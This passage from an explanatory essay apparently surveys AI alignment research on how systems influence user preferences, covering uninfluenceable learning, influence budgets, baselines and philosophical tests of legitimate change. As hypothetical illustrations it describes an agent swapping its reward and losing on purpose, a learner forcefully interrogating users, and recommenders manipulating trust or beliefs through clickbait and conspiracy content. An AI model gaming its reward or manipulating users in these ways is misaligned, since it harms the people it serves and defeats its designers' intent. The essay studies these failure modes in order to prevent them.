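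An agent can also exploit an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best to swap the rewards and then lose on purpose, because losing is easier than winning.

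Armstrong and colleagues show how to use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, a designer could tell the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written and put in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write its own message, but it would learn nothing from that message about what the person would have written. Natural-shifts reward uses a similar counterfactual for the person's state of mind. Assistance games are also uninfluenceable, because they assume that the person's $\theta$ is fixed from the start.

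This protection has disadvantages. Everitt and Hutter warn that an uninfluenceable learner may still seek information by bad means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. If it relies on a counterfactual, it may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance.

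### Influence as a side effect

Suppose Derek had put a note saying "help me become a poet" in an envelope before anyone switched on his assistant. The assistant's learning is uninfluenceable because it can't affect what the note says, but the assistant still turns him into someone who hates being a poet.

This is consistent with the earlier results, which use a narrower idea of an incentive. For Everitt and Hutter, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues' broader definition also covers side effects that earn no reward. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible, and random actions happen to alter the user's views. The objective then has an influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition but not under Everitt and Hutter's, because the altered views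 earn no reward.

A system with no direct incentive to change a reward function can still do so as a side effect, a problem Everitt and Hutter leave to future work. Carroll and colleagues report that work on direct incentives often assumes accidental influence is less harmful than influence a system benefits from. They doubt that this holds in many real settings, and cite a simulated recommender from 2022 as a counterexample. When reaching a goal changes the person, as it does for Derek, optimising harder for the goal makes the change more certain. The assumption still has some appeal, because a system has no incentive to find ever stronger side effects.

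### Influence budgets

*Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper from January 2026, accepts that systems will change people and tries to limit the amount. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but only over policies that satisfy several constraints. One of them compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

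$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B,\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\text{ for all }t.$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance, $B$ is the total *influence budget*, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a limit at each step.

Suppose Diana's liking for exercise would stay at 20 out of 100 under the baseline, and a trainer raises it to 30. The change uses 60 points of the budget if it lasts six weeks and 100 if it lasts ten, so the rule penalises a good habit more the longer it lasts. The formula uses $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the distance from the baseline, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change. With $\delta_{\max}=10$, the trainer could raise Diana's liking to 30 in a single week, but could never raise it to 31, however slowly.

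The formula also compares averages, which can hide large changes. If a recommender is equally likely to move someone 40 points towards a political party or 40 points away from it, their expected position doesn't change and the recommender uses none of its budget. Constrained real-time reward would forbid such shifts because it compares whole distributions.

Other constraints cover different kinds of harm. For example, the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences, and the person must broadly endorse the outcome at the end. The endorsement constraint has the same weakness as final reward, since the system may have changed the person who gives the endorsement, but the influence budget limits that change. The paper describes the framework as a sketch. It doesn't specify the distance measure, the size of the budget or the baseline, and it reports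 no experiments.

### When "no system" isn't a real alternative

Natural shifts, the ban on influence, ParetoUD and influence budgets all need a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use inaction as the baseline, but a recommender has to show something. In their clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes might do so by default, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

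The choice of baseline can reverse which behaviour an objective rewards. In the ten-step clickbait example, if the baseline is news, constrained real-time reward requires the recommender to leave the user's trust unchanged to the end, so it shows news ten times, for 100 points. If the baseline is a feed full of clickbait, the user would have become disillusioned after the first step. The constraint, though meant to prevent influence, then forces the recommender to harm the user by disillusioning them too. Its best policy is to show clickbait once and news nine times, for 57 points.

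*Constructive Alignment* lets the baseline depend on the setting, so it might be minimal intervention in one case and a human tutor in another. The paper acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. Leaving the person alone may then protect them from manipulation without protecting their ability to run their own life. Choosing a better baseline requires judging how the person ought to develop, which using a baseline was supposed to avoid.

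Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but still find the concept useful for analysing a system's properties. They argue that developers should be especially careful about influence where no sensible baseline exists.

### Influence that people ask for

Some people use a system because they want it to change them. For example, a student may ask a tutor to help them understand and enjoy mathematics. A ban on influencing cognitive states can forbid the lessons, because those states include beliefs. ParetoUD permits the lessons if every version of the student prefers them to no lessons, but forbids them if the tutor could produce a bored version who would prefer none.

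The student's request is also hard to express in this formalism, because the reward $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ scores what happens in the world, not a change from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score such changes directly. The student could then assign reward to becoming someone who enjoys mathematics, and Derek could ask to become a poet on the condition that he wouldn't hate it.

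Carroll and colleagues trace several philosophical answers to the question of who decides whether a change was good. Derek Parfit's present-aim theory holds that people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones, which resembles initial reward. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges themselves better off afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected that manipulation can produce this approval, and suggested that the person should approve both before and after. Bob's conversion passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test from one nudge to a whole policy and is similarly strict. Diana's case fails it too, because she objects while she is tired.

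Paul has also argued that people have no rational basis for decisions that change who they are. Pettigrew's answer is to take a weighted average of what the different selves want. If natural Bob's judgement has weight $w$ and influenced Bob's has weight $1-w$, showing a conspiracy theory is better than inaction when

$$200(1-w)>110w,$$

which means that $w$ is below about 0.65. Diana's ratings are the same as Bob's, so the trainer should nudge her if tired Diana's weight is below 0.65. To protect Bob and still help Diana, a designer has to give natural Bob more than 65% of the weight and tired Diana less. Nothing in their reward functions can justify the difference.
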